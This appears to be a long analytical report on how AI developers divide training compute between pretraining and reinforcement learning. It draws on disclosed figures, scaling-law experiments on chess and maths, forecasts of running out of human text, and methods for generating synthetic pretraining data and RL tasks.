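OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta do not appear to have disclosed the RL share of training for their main 2026 models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a partial exception, but only because a description of its RL is public. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), which announces a coding model built on K3, says the base "had already undergone extensive RL" for agentic coding. Cognition then added more RL and gained another five or six points on many benchmarks. The announcement does not give the RL share for either company's training.

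OpenAI and Anthropic have released a different measurement, pretraining loss, which is the average penalty a model incurs when predicting the next token. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures in November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Both want to help developers agree on how fast to advance. As Kaplan points out, pretraining loss doesn't depend on RL, so neither company's figures can show its RL share. But comparing loss with a measure of ability shows how much models improved while their pretraining did not.

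OpenAI's models improved a good deal from GPT-4o to o3, although their loss barely changed. A table in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, gives GPT-4o, o1 and o3 nearly identical losses of about 0.90, but scores of 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had similar losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. As Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cautions, the scores come from different evaluation set-ups, so small gaps mean little. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is harder to dismiss, and it fits Kourabi and Patel's account of a shared base.

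Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also reads the data as showing that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training. He dates a revival of pretraining to GPT-5.3. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, put the turning point in February 2026. OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Ord suspects that the acceleration is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI concedes that its test set, drawn from its own codebase, is small. If the acceleration is real, pretraining and RL were both advancing in 2026, and RL's share could have risen or fallen.

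Anthropic has also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs in total, some of them considerably less. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish announced this in December, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), which adds that laboratories usually keep such numbers secret for competitive reasons. McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes post-training and RL, according to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, because the statement covers only "most" models. The limit does not show how Anthropic divided the compute among stages of training.

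The table below gives every ratio relative to the pretraining of the base model, so 100% means parity.

| Model | RL or post-training, relative to pretraining | Source of the figure | Unit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (announced late 2024) | ten times o1's, level unknown | OpenAI | unlabelled, probably RL compute | no absolute amount |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | about 5% | DeepSeek's R1 paper | GPU-hours | includes some fine-tuning |
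| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (2025) | under 1% | Epoch AI | FLOPs | model also learned from R1's output |
| Phi-4-reasoning (2025) | under 0.01% | Epoch AI | FLOPs | model also learned from o3-mini's output |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | likely under 5% | Kourabi and Patel | compute | analysts' estimate, all post-training |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | about 100% | xAI | not stated | launch claim |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (late 2025) | over 10% | *DeepSeek-V3.2* | cost | all post-training |
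| Qwen (January 2026) | around 5% | Kourabi and Patel | compute | analysts' estimate, all post-training |
| Composer 1.5 (early 2026) | over 100% | Cursor | compute | all post-training, no amounts |
| Composer 2.5 (2026) | about 570% | Cursor | compute | includes continued pretraining |
| 2026 flagships of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta | none public | – | – | – |

### Epoch AI's forecast

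In 2025 Epoch AI predicted that growth in the compute used for reasoning RL would soon have to slow. If that compute kept increasing tenfold every few months, as it had from o1 to o3, it would match the compute used in the largest training runs of any kind by about 2026. After that it could grow only as fast as training compute overall, roughly fourfold a year.

The forecast started from R1's level, which Epoch AI had overestimated. But at tenfold growth every three to five months, a fivefold error shifts the date by only two to four months.

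The assumed growth rate is the weaker part of the prediction. DeepSeek went from about 5% with R1 to over 10% with V3.2 in most of a year. "Over 10%" is only a lower limit, but if DeepSeek's RL had grown tenfold in that time, it would probably have reported a budget near 50%. The estimates for Qwen and Gemini 2.5 Pro are even lower. xAI, however, reported parity well before the predicted date.

Parity within one model is also easier to reach than the target Epoch AI named, which was the compute of the industry's largest training runs. Epoch AI already put those above 10²⁶ FLOPs in 2025. Composer 2.5 probably falls short of that. Its base, Kimi K2.5, has 32 billion active parameters, so if Moonshot trained it on 33 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek did with V4-Pro, the base took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. At 15% of the total, that puts all of Composer 2.5's training at about 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. Most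 of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train in total, so their RL must have as well.

The forecast was right that RL would stop being a minor addition at some leading developers by 2026. It is unknown whether any RL run has matched the largest pretraining runs in absolute terms, because developers have published the least about the models most likely to have done so.

Epoch AI listed a shortage of suitable hard problems among the things that might slow the growth. Cursor's turn to manufactured tasks suggests that developers did run into that limit and found at least one way around it. Policy could instead speed the growth. Pachocki proposed that laboratories agree on common limits based partly on pretraining loss. According to Radar Digital, Kaplan warns that limiting pretraining alone could lead developers to intensify RL instead.

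### Most research compute never reaches a released model

A company's spending is a poor guide to how it trained any particular model. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that the final runs behind released models, including both pretraining and post-training, accounted for 9.6% of research and development compute at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

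The total spending for the two Chinese companies comes from documents they filed before listing their shares. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs by converting each model's FLOPs into dollars, using assumed prices and hardware efficiency. One video model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40% of MiniMax's training total, and leaving out the Hailuo family lowers the final runs' share of the company's spending to about 12%. RL efficiency is the least certain input. The article's main text assumes that RL uses 5% to 20% of a chip's peak speed, while its appendix gives 1% to 10%, and halving the efficiency doubles the estimated cost. These uncertainties could change the percentages substantially without making final runs the larger part of spending.

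Anthropic's recent spending supports the same conclusion. At $2 per GPU-hour on the chips Denain and Wu assume, 10²⁶ FLOPs would cost about $225 million at a quarter of peak speed, or about $560 million at a tenth of peak speed, which is more typical of RL. According to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing in total between July and September 2026, including the cost of serving customers. A model at the 10²⁶ ceiling would account for only 2% to 6% of that.

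SemiAnalysis estimates, as Lambert shows, that pretraining will take 7% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute in late 2026, while post-training and RL will take 55%, up from 5% in early 2024. RL and other post-training would then take 89% of the compute in those two categories. Because that share covers both companies' combined compute and includes post-training other than RL, it does not show that a typical 2026 model gets 89% of its training from RL.

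The estimate doesn't support that. Pretraining accounts for 7% of company compute and RL for 55%, which makes 62% together. If final runs take a tenth of this, they use 6.2 percentage points, which is less than either category's share. The released models' training could therefore have been almost all pretraining or almost all RL. Neither extreme is realistic, but the company totals aren't enough to determine where between them the real models lie. Some of the 55% may not train anything, since Lambert lists automated graders and the monitoring of models' reasoning among the reasons that RL at frontier laboratories uses so much compute.

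Reusing a base model widens the gap further. Suppose a company spends 100 units of compute on pretraining in one year, then builds three models from that base the next year, using 50 units of RL for each. All of the company's training compute in the second year goes to RL, but RL makes up only one-third of each model's total compute, because that total includes the 100 units of pretraining. OpenAI's long reliance on GPT-4o would have had this effect.

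Only training that shaped a model's own parameters affects its concepts. An abandoned experiment has no effect on them, however much compute it used. But RL on a specialist teacher can affect them through the data the teacher generates for the final model, even if the developer counts that compute as research.

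## What sets the best split between pretraining and reinforcement learning

The figures developers have disclosed show how they divided their compute, but not whether a different split would have produced a better model. A developer with a fixed budget should move compute from one stage to the other as long as doing so improves the finished model. At the best split, one more FLOP would improve the model equally in either stage.

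Suppose that every tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds $a$ points to a test score and every tenfold increase in RL compute adds $b$ points. The best RL share is then

$$\frac{b}{a+b}$$

whatever the size of the budget. If a tenfold increase in pretraining is worth three times as much as a tenfold increase in RL, then RL should get a quarter of the compute in a small model and a quarter in a huge one. The best share keeps rising only if something changes the ratio, for instance if the returns to pretraining fade faster than the returns to RL.

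### Thirty-six chess runs

Testing many splits at frontier scale would be extremely expensive, so Shen and colleagues tested them on chess. They turned human games from the website Lichess into text, using four tokens per move and a vocabulary of 81 tokens. They pretrained language models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, to predict the next token. They then fine-tuned the models on reasoning traces that write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. The traces came from a model pretrained in the same way, and contained chess moves and no words. Finally, they ran reinforcement learning with GRPO on puzzles with a single correct line of play. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if every move was right and 0 otherwise.

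For the RL stage they used four of the sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters) and started from versions saved at different points in pretraining, which gave 36 combinations. Within each run, the score rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of RL compute. The law they fitted to all the runs is

$$R = f\big(L(N,D)\big) + g(N,D)\,\big(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

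Here $R$ is the share of intermediate-difficulty puzzles the model solves, and $L$ is the pretraining loss of a model with $N$ parameters after $D$ tokens. $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference amount of RL compute, $10^{20}$ FLOPs. The function $f$ gives the score at that reference amount, and $g$ gives the slope, the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of RL, with a rank correlation between loss and score of −0.93 to −0.99. Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster during RL. Model size had a weaker effect on how fast models improved, with a coefficient about half as large as the one for tokens.

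As the total budget grew, the best split shifted toward RL. For the 20-million-parameter model, the RL share of the best measured runs rose from 5% to 32%. To compare model sizes, Shen and colleagues combined their law with a formula that predicts pretraining loss, and simulated hundreds of budgets for models of up to 2 billion parameters. The best RL share was about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model first became the best choice, and 28% at the corresponding budget for a 680-million-parameter model. A range of splits did nearly as well as the best one, but that whole range shifted toward RL as compute grew.

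The chess figures are shares of FLOPs. If an RL FLOP takes 2.5 times as much processor time as a pretraining FLOP, as in the V4-Pro example, RL that makes up 28% of the FLOPs takes about half of the GPU-hours. A developer budgeting by cost would therefore want somewhat less RL than the chess figures suggest.

Shen and colleagues also checked the pattern on mathematics. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web pages, and saved 14 versions during training. After the same fine-tuning and RL, the versions with more pretraining again scored higher and improved faster. This supports both terms of the law outside chess. It doesn't test how the best share changes with model size, because they used only one size.

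### One attempt or sixteen

The chess shares are the best ones for pass@1, the chance of solving a problem in a single attempt. Pass@16 is the chance that at least one of sixteen attempts succeeds, and a model can beat another on pass@1 but do worse on pass@16. For example, a model with a 20% chance of solving each puzzle on any attempt has a pass@1 of 20% and a pass@16 of 97%, while a model that always solves 40% of the puzzles and never solves the others scores 40% on both.

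RL steadily raised pass@1 in the chess runs. Pass@16 rose for the smallest model, but for the larger ones it stayed almost flat and sometimes fell slightly. Extra pretraining often raised pass@16 more than the same compute used for RL. The best split therefore depends on how people will use the model. If a developer can sample many attempts and check them easily, pretraining is worth relatively more.

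To find out why, Shen and colleagues sampled 128 reasoning traces for each puzzle and estimated how likely the model was to play each legal move before and after RL. On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes lifted a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three. But it also raised the probability of wrong moves that the model already favoured, which offset these gains in pass@16.

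The moves the model discovered were very rare before RL, but not absent. RL can reward a move only after the model has tried it. With the eight attempts per puzzle that Shen and colleagues used, a move with a 2% chance on each attempt turns up at least once in 15% of groups. If pretraining had made that move a million times rarer, it would almost never turn up, and RL would have little chance to reinforce it.

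Results from larger language models are similarly mixed. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained 14-billion-parameter Qwen and 12-billion-parameter Gemma models on 48,000 maths problems. The most common result was a higher pass@1 and a lower pass@1024. On a planning task called BoxNet, where the original Qwen model rarely succeeded, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. They also compared the strategies in Qwen's written solutions. After RL, the average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, yet 12.7% of the model's solutions used a strategy missing from 16 samples of the original model. Sixteen samples could easily miss a rare strategy, so some of these may not be new.

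Meta found no such trade-off. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), its announcement of a frontier model, charts pass@1 and pass@16 both rising linearly with the logarithm of RL steps. Those scores are for tasks in the training data, whereas Shen and colleagues tested on new puzzles. Even so, the chart is a reason not to treat flat pass@16 as a fixed property of RL.

### Where the straight line bends

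A straight line can't describe RL forever, since no model can solve more than 100% of its problems. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve instead:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

The score starts at $R_0$ and levels off at a ceiling, $A$. The model has made half of its possible gain when RL compute reaches $C_{\text{mid}}$, and $B$ sets how steeply the score rises. The experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems with verifiable answers. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the scores over the next 50,000.

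With $B$ at 2, which is about the value measured for the paper's best recipe, a model at $C_{\text{mid}}$ has made 50% of its possible gain. Three times as much compute takes it to 90%, and ten times as much takes it to 99%. On a logarithmic compute scale, a straight line through the midpoint with the same slope would reach 165% at ten times the compute, which is impossible.

The chess law is a straight-line approximation to this curve. Shen and colleagues chose it because most of their runs ended before the scores levelled off, and they warn against reading it as evidence of unlimited improvement. They also tested how well the law predicts results for a model size left out of the fit. The typical error was 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points for the three smaller sizes, but 4.8 points for the largest. A forecast for a frontier model would have to extrapolate much further, because the simulated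 budgets stop at $10^{21}$ FLOPs and DeepSeek used nearly 10,000 times as much to pretrain V4-Pro.

Even a short extrapolation can go wrong. Cheng and colleagues fitted both laws almost perfectly to the first 200 steps of two Qwen runs, then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The run on maths alone stayed close to the straight line, while the run on maths and code levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Predictions for coding and planning tests were less reliable than those for maths.

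RL without pretraining can scale even less regularly. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents from scratch on two video games. In one, Craftax, the best model size did not increase steadily with compute, although the overall trend still gave good predictions. They argue that some environments may have no scaling law.

The best split depends more on the ceiling on what RL can achieve than on the exact shape of the curve. Only the 20-million-parameter chess runs went far enough for Shen and colleagues to estimate this ceiling. Their ten estimates ranged from 12% to 47% of puzzles solved, and the versions with lower pretraining loss generally had higher ceilings. Near its ceiling, a model gains almost nothing from more of the same RL, but better pretraining could raise the ceiling.

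Khatri and colleagues found the same advantage for a stronger starting model. Llama 4 Scout, which has 17 billion active parameters, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of its RL compute and had a much higher ceiling. But better RL methods also raised ceilings. Allowing longer attempts raised the ceiling but slowed early progress. In an early version of their recipe, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. A plateau may therefore reflect the limit of a particular method, and a better RL method may still improve performance.

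### Ord's estimate of RL's returns

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares RL with inference compute, the compute a model uses while answering. In OpenAI's launch charts for o1, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the model's score on the AIME mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL would take a 10,000-fold increase. The o3 chart fits this estimate, with a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

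Ord then compares RL with pretraining. Earlier research suggested that a thousandfold increase in inference compute improves performance about as much as a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute. That hundredfold increase is roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next. If RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference does, making the same step through RL would take a millionfold increase in RL compute.

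A tenfold increase in RL compute adds little to total training compute only while RL is a small share of it. When RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, the increase raises the total by about 9%, but when the two use equal compute, it multiplies the total by 5.5. In November 2025, Ord expected that one or two more jumps in reasoning would end the period when RL could be scaled up with little extra total compute.

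The estimate of one million is sensitive to its assumptions because it multiplies two rough exchange rates. It falls to ten thousand if RL needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute as pretraining for the same gain, instead of three times as many. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to Ord, the research group Epoch AI agrees that inference compute is often the cheaper choice for tasks a model can already solve. But it thinks there is little data on RL scaling and that RL has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. It also points out that RL can enable a model to solve tasks that it couldn't have solved before with any amount of inference compute.

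The low information content of rewards, Ord's explanation for the shallow slope, doesn't fully account for it. If RL were a thousand times less efficient throughout, its line on a logarithmic chart would move sideways without becoming flatter. For the line to flatten, the disadvantage has to grow during training. Longer attempts could have that effect. R1-Zero's answers grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over some 8,000 steps. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total tokens grow with the square of the number of steps, so a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many scored attempts. Developers can partly control this growth in length. Meta penalises long thinking, and reports that Muse Spark learned to solve some problems with far fewer tokens.

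RL can also warrant a large share of the budget even if it scales poorly. If a tenfold increase in RL helps a third as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining, as Ord's figure of a million implies, the formula at the start of this section gives RL 25% of the budget and pretraining 75%. RL's share falls within the 20% to 28% range from the chess simulation, but this is probably a coincidence, since the two estimates use different tests and very different models.

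### Running out of tasks and running out of text

To keep raising the RL share, a developer needs more checkable problems of the right difficulty. Khatri and colleagues increased RL compute by training repeatedly on the same roughly 52,000 maths problems, and reached a higher performance ceiling when they permanently dropped any problem the model had learned to solve at least 90% of the time. Stronger chess models likewise gained little from more RL on the easiest puzzles, because they already solved nearly all of them. For a later model, Meta greatly increased training compute on coding tasks and made the training environments more diverse, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026) in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*.

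Skills learned on checkable tasks don't reliably carry over to other tasks. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma on identical maths problems, and on many tests outside maths, one model improved while the other got worse. RL on maths and code is therefore an uncertain substitute for pretraining in subjects such as law or history, where automatic checks are harder to write.

Pretraining has its own limit, the amount of text people have written. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It forecast that language models would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. The early end of that forecast now looks too soon, at least for developers who publish their figures, because V4-Pro and Microsoft AI's model each used only about a tenth of the central estimate in pretraining.

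The compute needed to pretrain on that whole stock depends on the size of the model. A well-known rule of thumb is to use about 20 training tokens per parameter. By that rule, 300 trillion tokens would suit a model with 15 trillion parameters, which would take $2.7 \times 10^{28}$ FLOPs to pretrain. V4-Pro trained on about 670 tokens per active parameter. At that ratio, a developer would run out of text at about $8 \times 10^{26}$ FLOPs, only about 80 times V4-Pro's pretraining compute.

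Developers have learned to get more from each pretraining FLOP. Meta reports that its new recipe reaches the same capabilities as its earlier Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. Magic, a small AI company, reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched V4-Pro's base model with about a fiftieth of the FLOPs, for around $0.5 million. Magic measured this by how well the models predict unseen code, research papers and worked maths solutions. With ten times more compute, its model predicted these texts better than any open base model it tested. Magic concentrates on software and AI research and gives lower priority to subjects such as local news, so the gain isn't uniform across subjects.

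Such gains show that pretraining is still worthwhile, but they can move the best split either way. A developer can use them to build a much better base model, which according to the chess law would also make RL more productive. Or the developer can build the same base model for less and spend the savings elsewhere. If pretraining and RL initially cost the same and pretraining becomes ten times cheaper, RL's share of the total cost rises from 50% to 91%, even if spending on RL doesn't change.

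### Whether human text would shrink to nothing

A rising RL share can go together with a growing amount of human text. Suppose DeepSeek added RL to V4-Pro until it made up 28% of the total, then increased the total a hundredfold for a later model and raised the RL share to 50%. Pretraining compute would still grow 69-fold. If that growth went equally into more parameters and more tokens, the new model would train on about 275 trillion tokens, more than eight times as many as V4-Pro. (This assumes that the extra text is human, which a developer need not choose.)

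Under the chess law, the best RL share doesn't approach 100% either. It approaches 50% as the compute budget becomes enormous. Pretraining loss has a floor, so $f$ eventually stops rising. Further gains then come from the slope $g$, which grows with the logarithm of pretraining compute, multiplied by a term that grows with the logarithm of RL compute. That product is largest when compute is split almost evenly. Budgets of this size are far outside the range in which the law holds, so 50% is not a forecast for real models.

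A shortage of text could lower pretraining's share of compute further. If a developer stopped pretraining at $8 \times 10^{26}$ FLOPs because the text had run out, and then used nine times as much compute on RL, pretraining would make up 10% of the total. The model would still have learned from all 300 trillion tokens. Whether so much RL would be worth paying for depends on the supply of new tasks and on how high better methods can raise the performance ceiling.

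To reduce the amount of human text itself, a developer would have to pretrain for less time or on other data. The chess experiments are evidence against pretraining for less time, because RL brought limited gains when it started from weakly pretrained models. They didn't test pretraining on other data, since all 36 runs started from models pretrained on human games.

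## How synthetic text is made and how much of it is still human

Developers who want more pretraining data than people have written mostly use models to generate it. The results range from lightly edited web pages to meaningless strings of brackets. Human influence can enter such data through the documents that a model rewrites, people's choice of subjects, and the human text that the generating model was trained on. Even a synthetic encyclopedia with no human-written sentences may therefore sort things into much the same categories as people do.

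To see what each method keeps, take an invented paragraph from a personal website:

> My grandmother had banana trees behind the house. She liked to tell us they weren't trees at all, just very big herbs. After one fruited she cut it down, and by the next year another had come up beside it.

The paragraph relies on the everyday category "tree", the botanical category "herb" and a lot of knowledge about families and gardens. The grandmother's correction makes sense only to a reader who knows both ways of classifying the plant.

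### Rephrased documents

In rephrasing, a developer prompts a model to rewrite human documents, for example in the style of Wikipedia, and then trains on the output, usually together with the originals. The banana paragraph might become: "The banana plant is a large herb, commonly known as a tree. Growers cut the stem after fruiting, and a new shoot emerges from the base."

The rewrite keeps both plant categories but leaves out the grandmother. The original also used the word "tree" the way people do, while the rewrite only mentions that usage. If models learn everyday categories from how people use words, a rewrite can keep every botanical fact and still remove some of the evidence for the category. Rewrites usually lose some detail too. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), Wikipedia-style rewrites averaged 708 tokens, compared with 1,243 for web documents,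 partly because each rewrite was limited to 1,024 tokens.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compared kinds of synthetic text by training more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model rewrote web pages either as clear encyclopedic prose or as questions and answers. Training on rewrites alone was no faster than on the web pages, but a mix of one-third rewrites and two-thirds web pages reached the same loss five to ten times faster at larger data budgets. The best synthetic share settled at around 30%.

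Kang and colleagues measured loss on mostly human text, so their test mainly measures how well a model predicts human writing. That makes the result for mixtures more impressive. However, their web pages were unfiltered, and a good filter might have produced part of the same gain.

The rewriting instruction makes a large difference to how well the trained model performs. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve instructions. For each one, a small Gemma model rewrote educational web pages, and a new 1.2-billion-parameter model was trained on 21 billion tokens, half from the rewrites and half from original pages. The new models' average scores on twelve benchmarks were 13.1 with rewrites as Wikipedia-style prose, 14.8 with tables and 15.3 with mathematical word problems. A model trained on DCLM, the best-scoring ordinary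 web corpus, averaged 13.8.

Eleven of the twelve rewriting instructions improved on the educational pages they started from, which scored 11.8 on their own. Most of the older instructions still scored below DCLM, but DCLM wasn't their source text, so that doesn't show they were useless. The benchmarks include maths word problems and questions about tables, so some of the advantage of those two formats may come from practice with the format.

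If the banana paragraph were rewritten as a word problem, the reader might have to work out how many plants a gardener has after cutting down four and letting two shoots grow from each. The problem would work just as well with rose bushes, so the most useful format in this study can also discard most of the source's information about its subject.

Larger rewriting models brought little benefit. A Gemma model with 27 billion parameters produced slightly worse word problems for training than one with 1 billion (14.8 against 15.3). Kang and colleagues found no consistent gain from generators above about 8 billion parameters. This suggests that rephrasing helps mainly by changing the form of the source's content, and less by adding the generator's own knowledge.

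### Keeping rewrites faithful

A rewriting model may also change the facts. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) built a system called SYNPRO to prevent this. It uses a 1-billion-parameter model to rephrase documents and to reformat them, for example as a question with an answer. Before special training, only 35% of the model's reformatted outputs were faithful to the source.

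Yu and Xiong trained the rewriter with RL, using a reward that combined scores for writing quality, faithfulness and how much the model in pretraining was likely to learn from the text. Faithfulness rose to 96%, although the judge that measured it had also supplied the reward. In a separate check on the names of people, places and other entities, 76% of SYNPRO's outputs passed an 80% threshold, up from 62% before training. To test rephrasing, the researchers sorted 500 texts into eight clusters by meaning. 99% of SYNPRO's rewrites stayed in the same cluster as the original, compared with 42% of the untrained rewriter's.

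The main experiment tested how much a model could learn from a small amount of human text. A 1.1-billion-parameter model had only 2.2 billion human tokens, a tenth of what the usual rule recommends. Training on those tokens repeatedly until the model stopped improving gave an average score of 51.7% on nine tests. SYNPRO reached 55.8% after 56.8 billion training tokens, slightly above the 55.6% from the same number of distinct human tokens. Training and running the rewriter took 19.2% of all GPU-hours. The share rose to 26.7% for a 400-million-parameter model because pretraining a smaller model takes fewer GPU-hours.

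The SYNPRO model and the model trained on distinct human text had equal averages but did better on different tests. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, the SYNPRO model scored 45.9% and the human-text model 40.6%. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, the human-text model scored higher, 52.6% to 49.2%. The same pattern appeared in all five of the paper's settings. Rewriting seems to make up for missing human text better in answering questions than in predicting how an ordinary passage continues.

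SYNPRO also changed the mix of text the model trained on. Over successive rounds of RL, factual items rose from 45% to 54% of the reformatted text, while analytical and comparative items declined. The source documents were still human, but the model's training needs increasingly determined which parts of them were repeated in training.

### Text from human seeds

A generator can also start from much less than a document. In Kang and colleagues' textbook experiment, the generator wrote new chapters of about 450 tokens from keywords or outlines drawn from web pages. Training on these textbooks alone gave notably higher loss than training on web pages. A mixture with one-third textbooks overtook web text after about 20 billion tokens, but in their projections a mixture with two-thirds never did. Rephrased text wasn't this sensitive to the ratio, which suggests that the human document supplies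 something a few keywords can't.

SYNTH, a fully synthetic corpus from the French developer PleIAs and its academic partners, uses richer seeds. According to *It's All Training* (2026), the paper describing it, the seeds are 58,698 Wikipedia articles. About 50,000 come from a list of "vital" articles that Wikipedia's volunteers maintain, and the rest cover law, medicine and chemistry. The team also added some practical material, mainly recipes. The main part of the corpus takes four steps:

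1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro writes examples of the questions, reasoning and answers that the team wants.
2. The team fine-tunes two smaller models on these examples, one to write questions and one to answer them.
3. The question writer goes through every seed passage under randomly drawn constraints, such as the difficulty, the language and the kind of person asking.
4. The answering model receives each question with its source passage and a similar passage from elsewhere in the collection, then writes out reasoning and an answer.

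The random constraints are meant to keep the questions varied. When PleIAs simply prompted one large model with rotating instructions, its questions converged on a narrow range of phrasings. Gemini directly contributed only 133 million tokens over 81,264 calls, but the smaller models learned their style from it. Together, the models turned about 80 million tokens of seed text into nearly 80 billion tokens.

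SYNTH would start from an encyclopedia article on bananas rather than the grandmother's paragraph, and that article already treats the banana as a subject distinct from palms and lilies. The question writer might ask, "Is a banana tree really a tree?", and the answering model would explain that it is a giant herb. A fifth of the questions call for a refusal, a correction or a hedged answer. One such question might ask how many planks a banana tree yields. The resulting text would make the botanical category clear, but the everyday idea that a banana plant is a tree would appear mainly in the mistakes of imaginary users.

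Producing the final SYNTH corpus took about 6,100 hours on Nvidia H100 processors, or roughly 4.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs, not counting Gemini's compute. PleIAs divides those hours among the four models it trained on SYNTH. For the 600-million-parameter model, this gives 1,536 hours for generation and 843 for training, so generation took 65% of the total. Generation's share is smaller for SYNPRO because its generator is much smaller and training repeats its data many times. SYNTH's share would fall if more models were trained on it.

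PleIAs compared SYNTH with human text by training identical 600-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia and on educational PDFs, using about the same compute. It then briefly fine-tuned the two human-text models to answer questions, but the SYNTH model still led by 16 to 17 percentage points on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 on open-ended ones.

In an outside test, however, Niklaus and colleagues measured an average score of 10.0 for SYNTH's 2025 release and 13.8 for DCLM. Cosmopedia, another corpus of seeded text, also scored low at 10.3, while two rephrased corpora scored about 13.5. The models in this test completed text after seeing three worked examples, without any fine-tuning. SYNTH consists largely of questions with reasoning and answers, so it prepares a model better for PleIAs's tests than for this one. Both results can hold if SYNTH is an efficient way to make a small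 assistant but a poor general substitute for web text.

The choice of seeds also determines what a model knows. PleIAs tested its largest SYNTH model on 600 good Wikipedia articles outside the seed collection. The model declined to answer for 67% of them, compared with 20% for subjects in the seeds. A web-trained model with a similar number of active parameters declined for 7%. PleIAs acknowledges that its selection favours knowledge relevant to English-speaking Wikipedia contributors. The human categories that SYNTH keeps are therefore mostly those of encyclopedia editors.

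### Problems invented by a model and checked

A model can also invent RL problems and a way to score the answers. In *Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse et al., 2026), an AI agent does this from computer science papers. One model, Kimi K2.6, reads a paper and writes a question, a reference answer and a scoring guide. A weak model with 4 billion parameters and a strong one with 397 billion each try the question three times, and a judge scores their answers. The agent keeps the question if the strong model averages at least 65%, the weak one stays below 50% and the gap is at least 20 points. Otherwise it gives the question-writing model feedback on what went wrong and has it write another.

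Each accepted question took 6.6 rounds on average. Of the failed rounds, 80% produced questions that were too easy and 13% produced questions the strong model couldn't reliably answer. More than 10,000 papers yielded 2,800 accepted questions, and a final check for faults such as leaked references left 1,300.

Kulikov and colleagues then trained the weak model on these questions with RL. Its score on a held-out set of the harder questions rose from 37% to 63%. Training on the same number of questions generated from a single prompt raised it only to 50%. For legal documents, the method instead made the questions easier, because the first ones were so hard that the weak model averaged 16% and had little to learn from.

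The check is weaker than a unit test, however, because Kimi K2.6 wrote the questions, screened them, supplied the training reward and graded the final test. The same error could go undetected at every stage. SYNTH's arithmetic section uses a stronger check. A program changes the numbers in about 3,000 problem templates and recalculates the solution, but this works only where a program can compute the answer.

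People still supply the subject matter, since every question starts from a paper or a court opinion. But the acceptance rule selects questions on which two models differ, whether or not a scientist would find them interesting. Cursor similarly keeps human code when it deletes features from working programs, but lets an agent choose the exercise.

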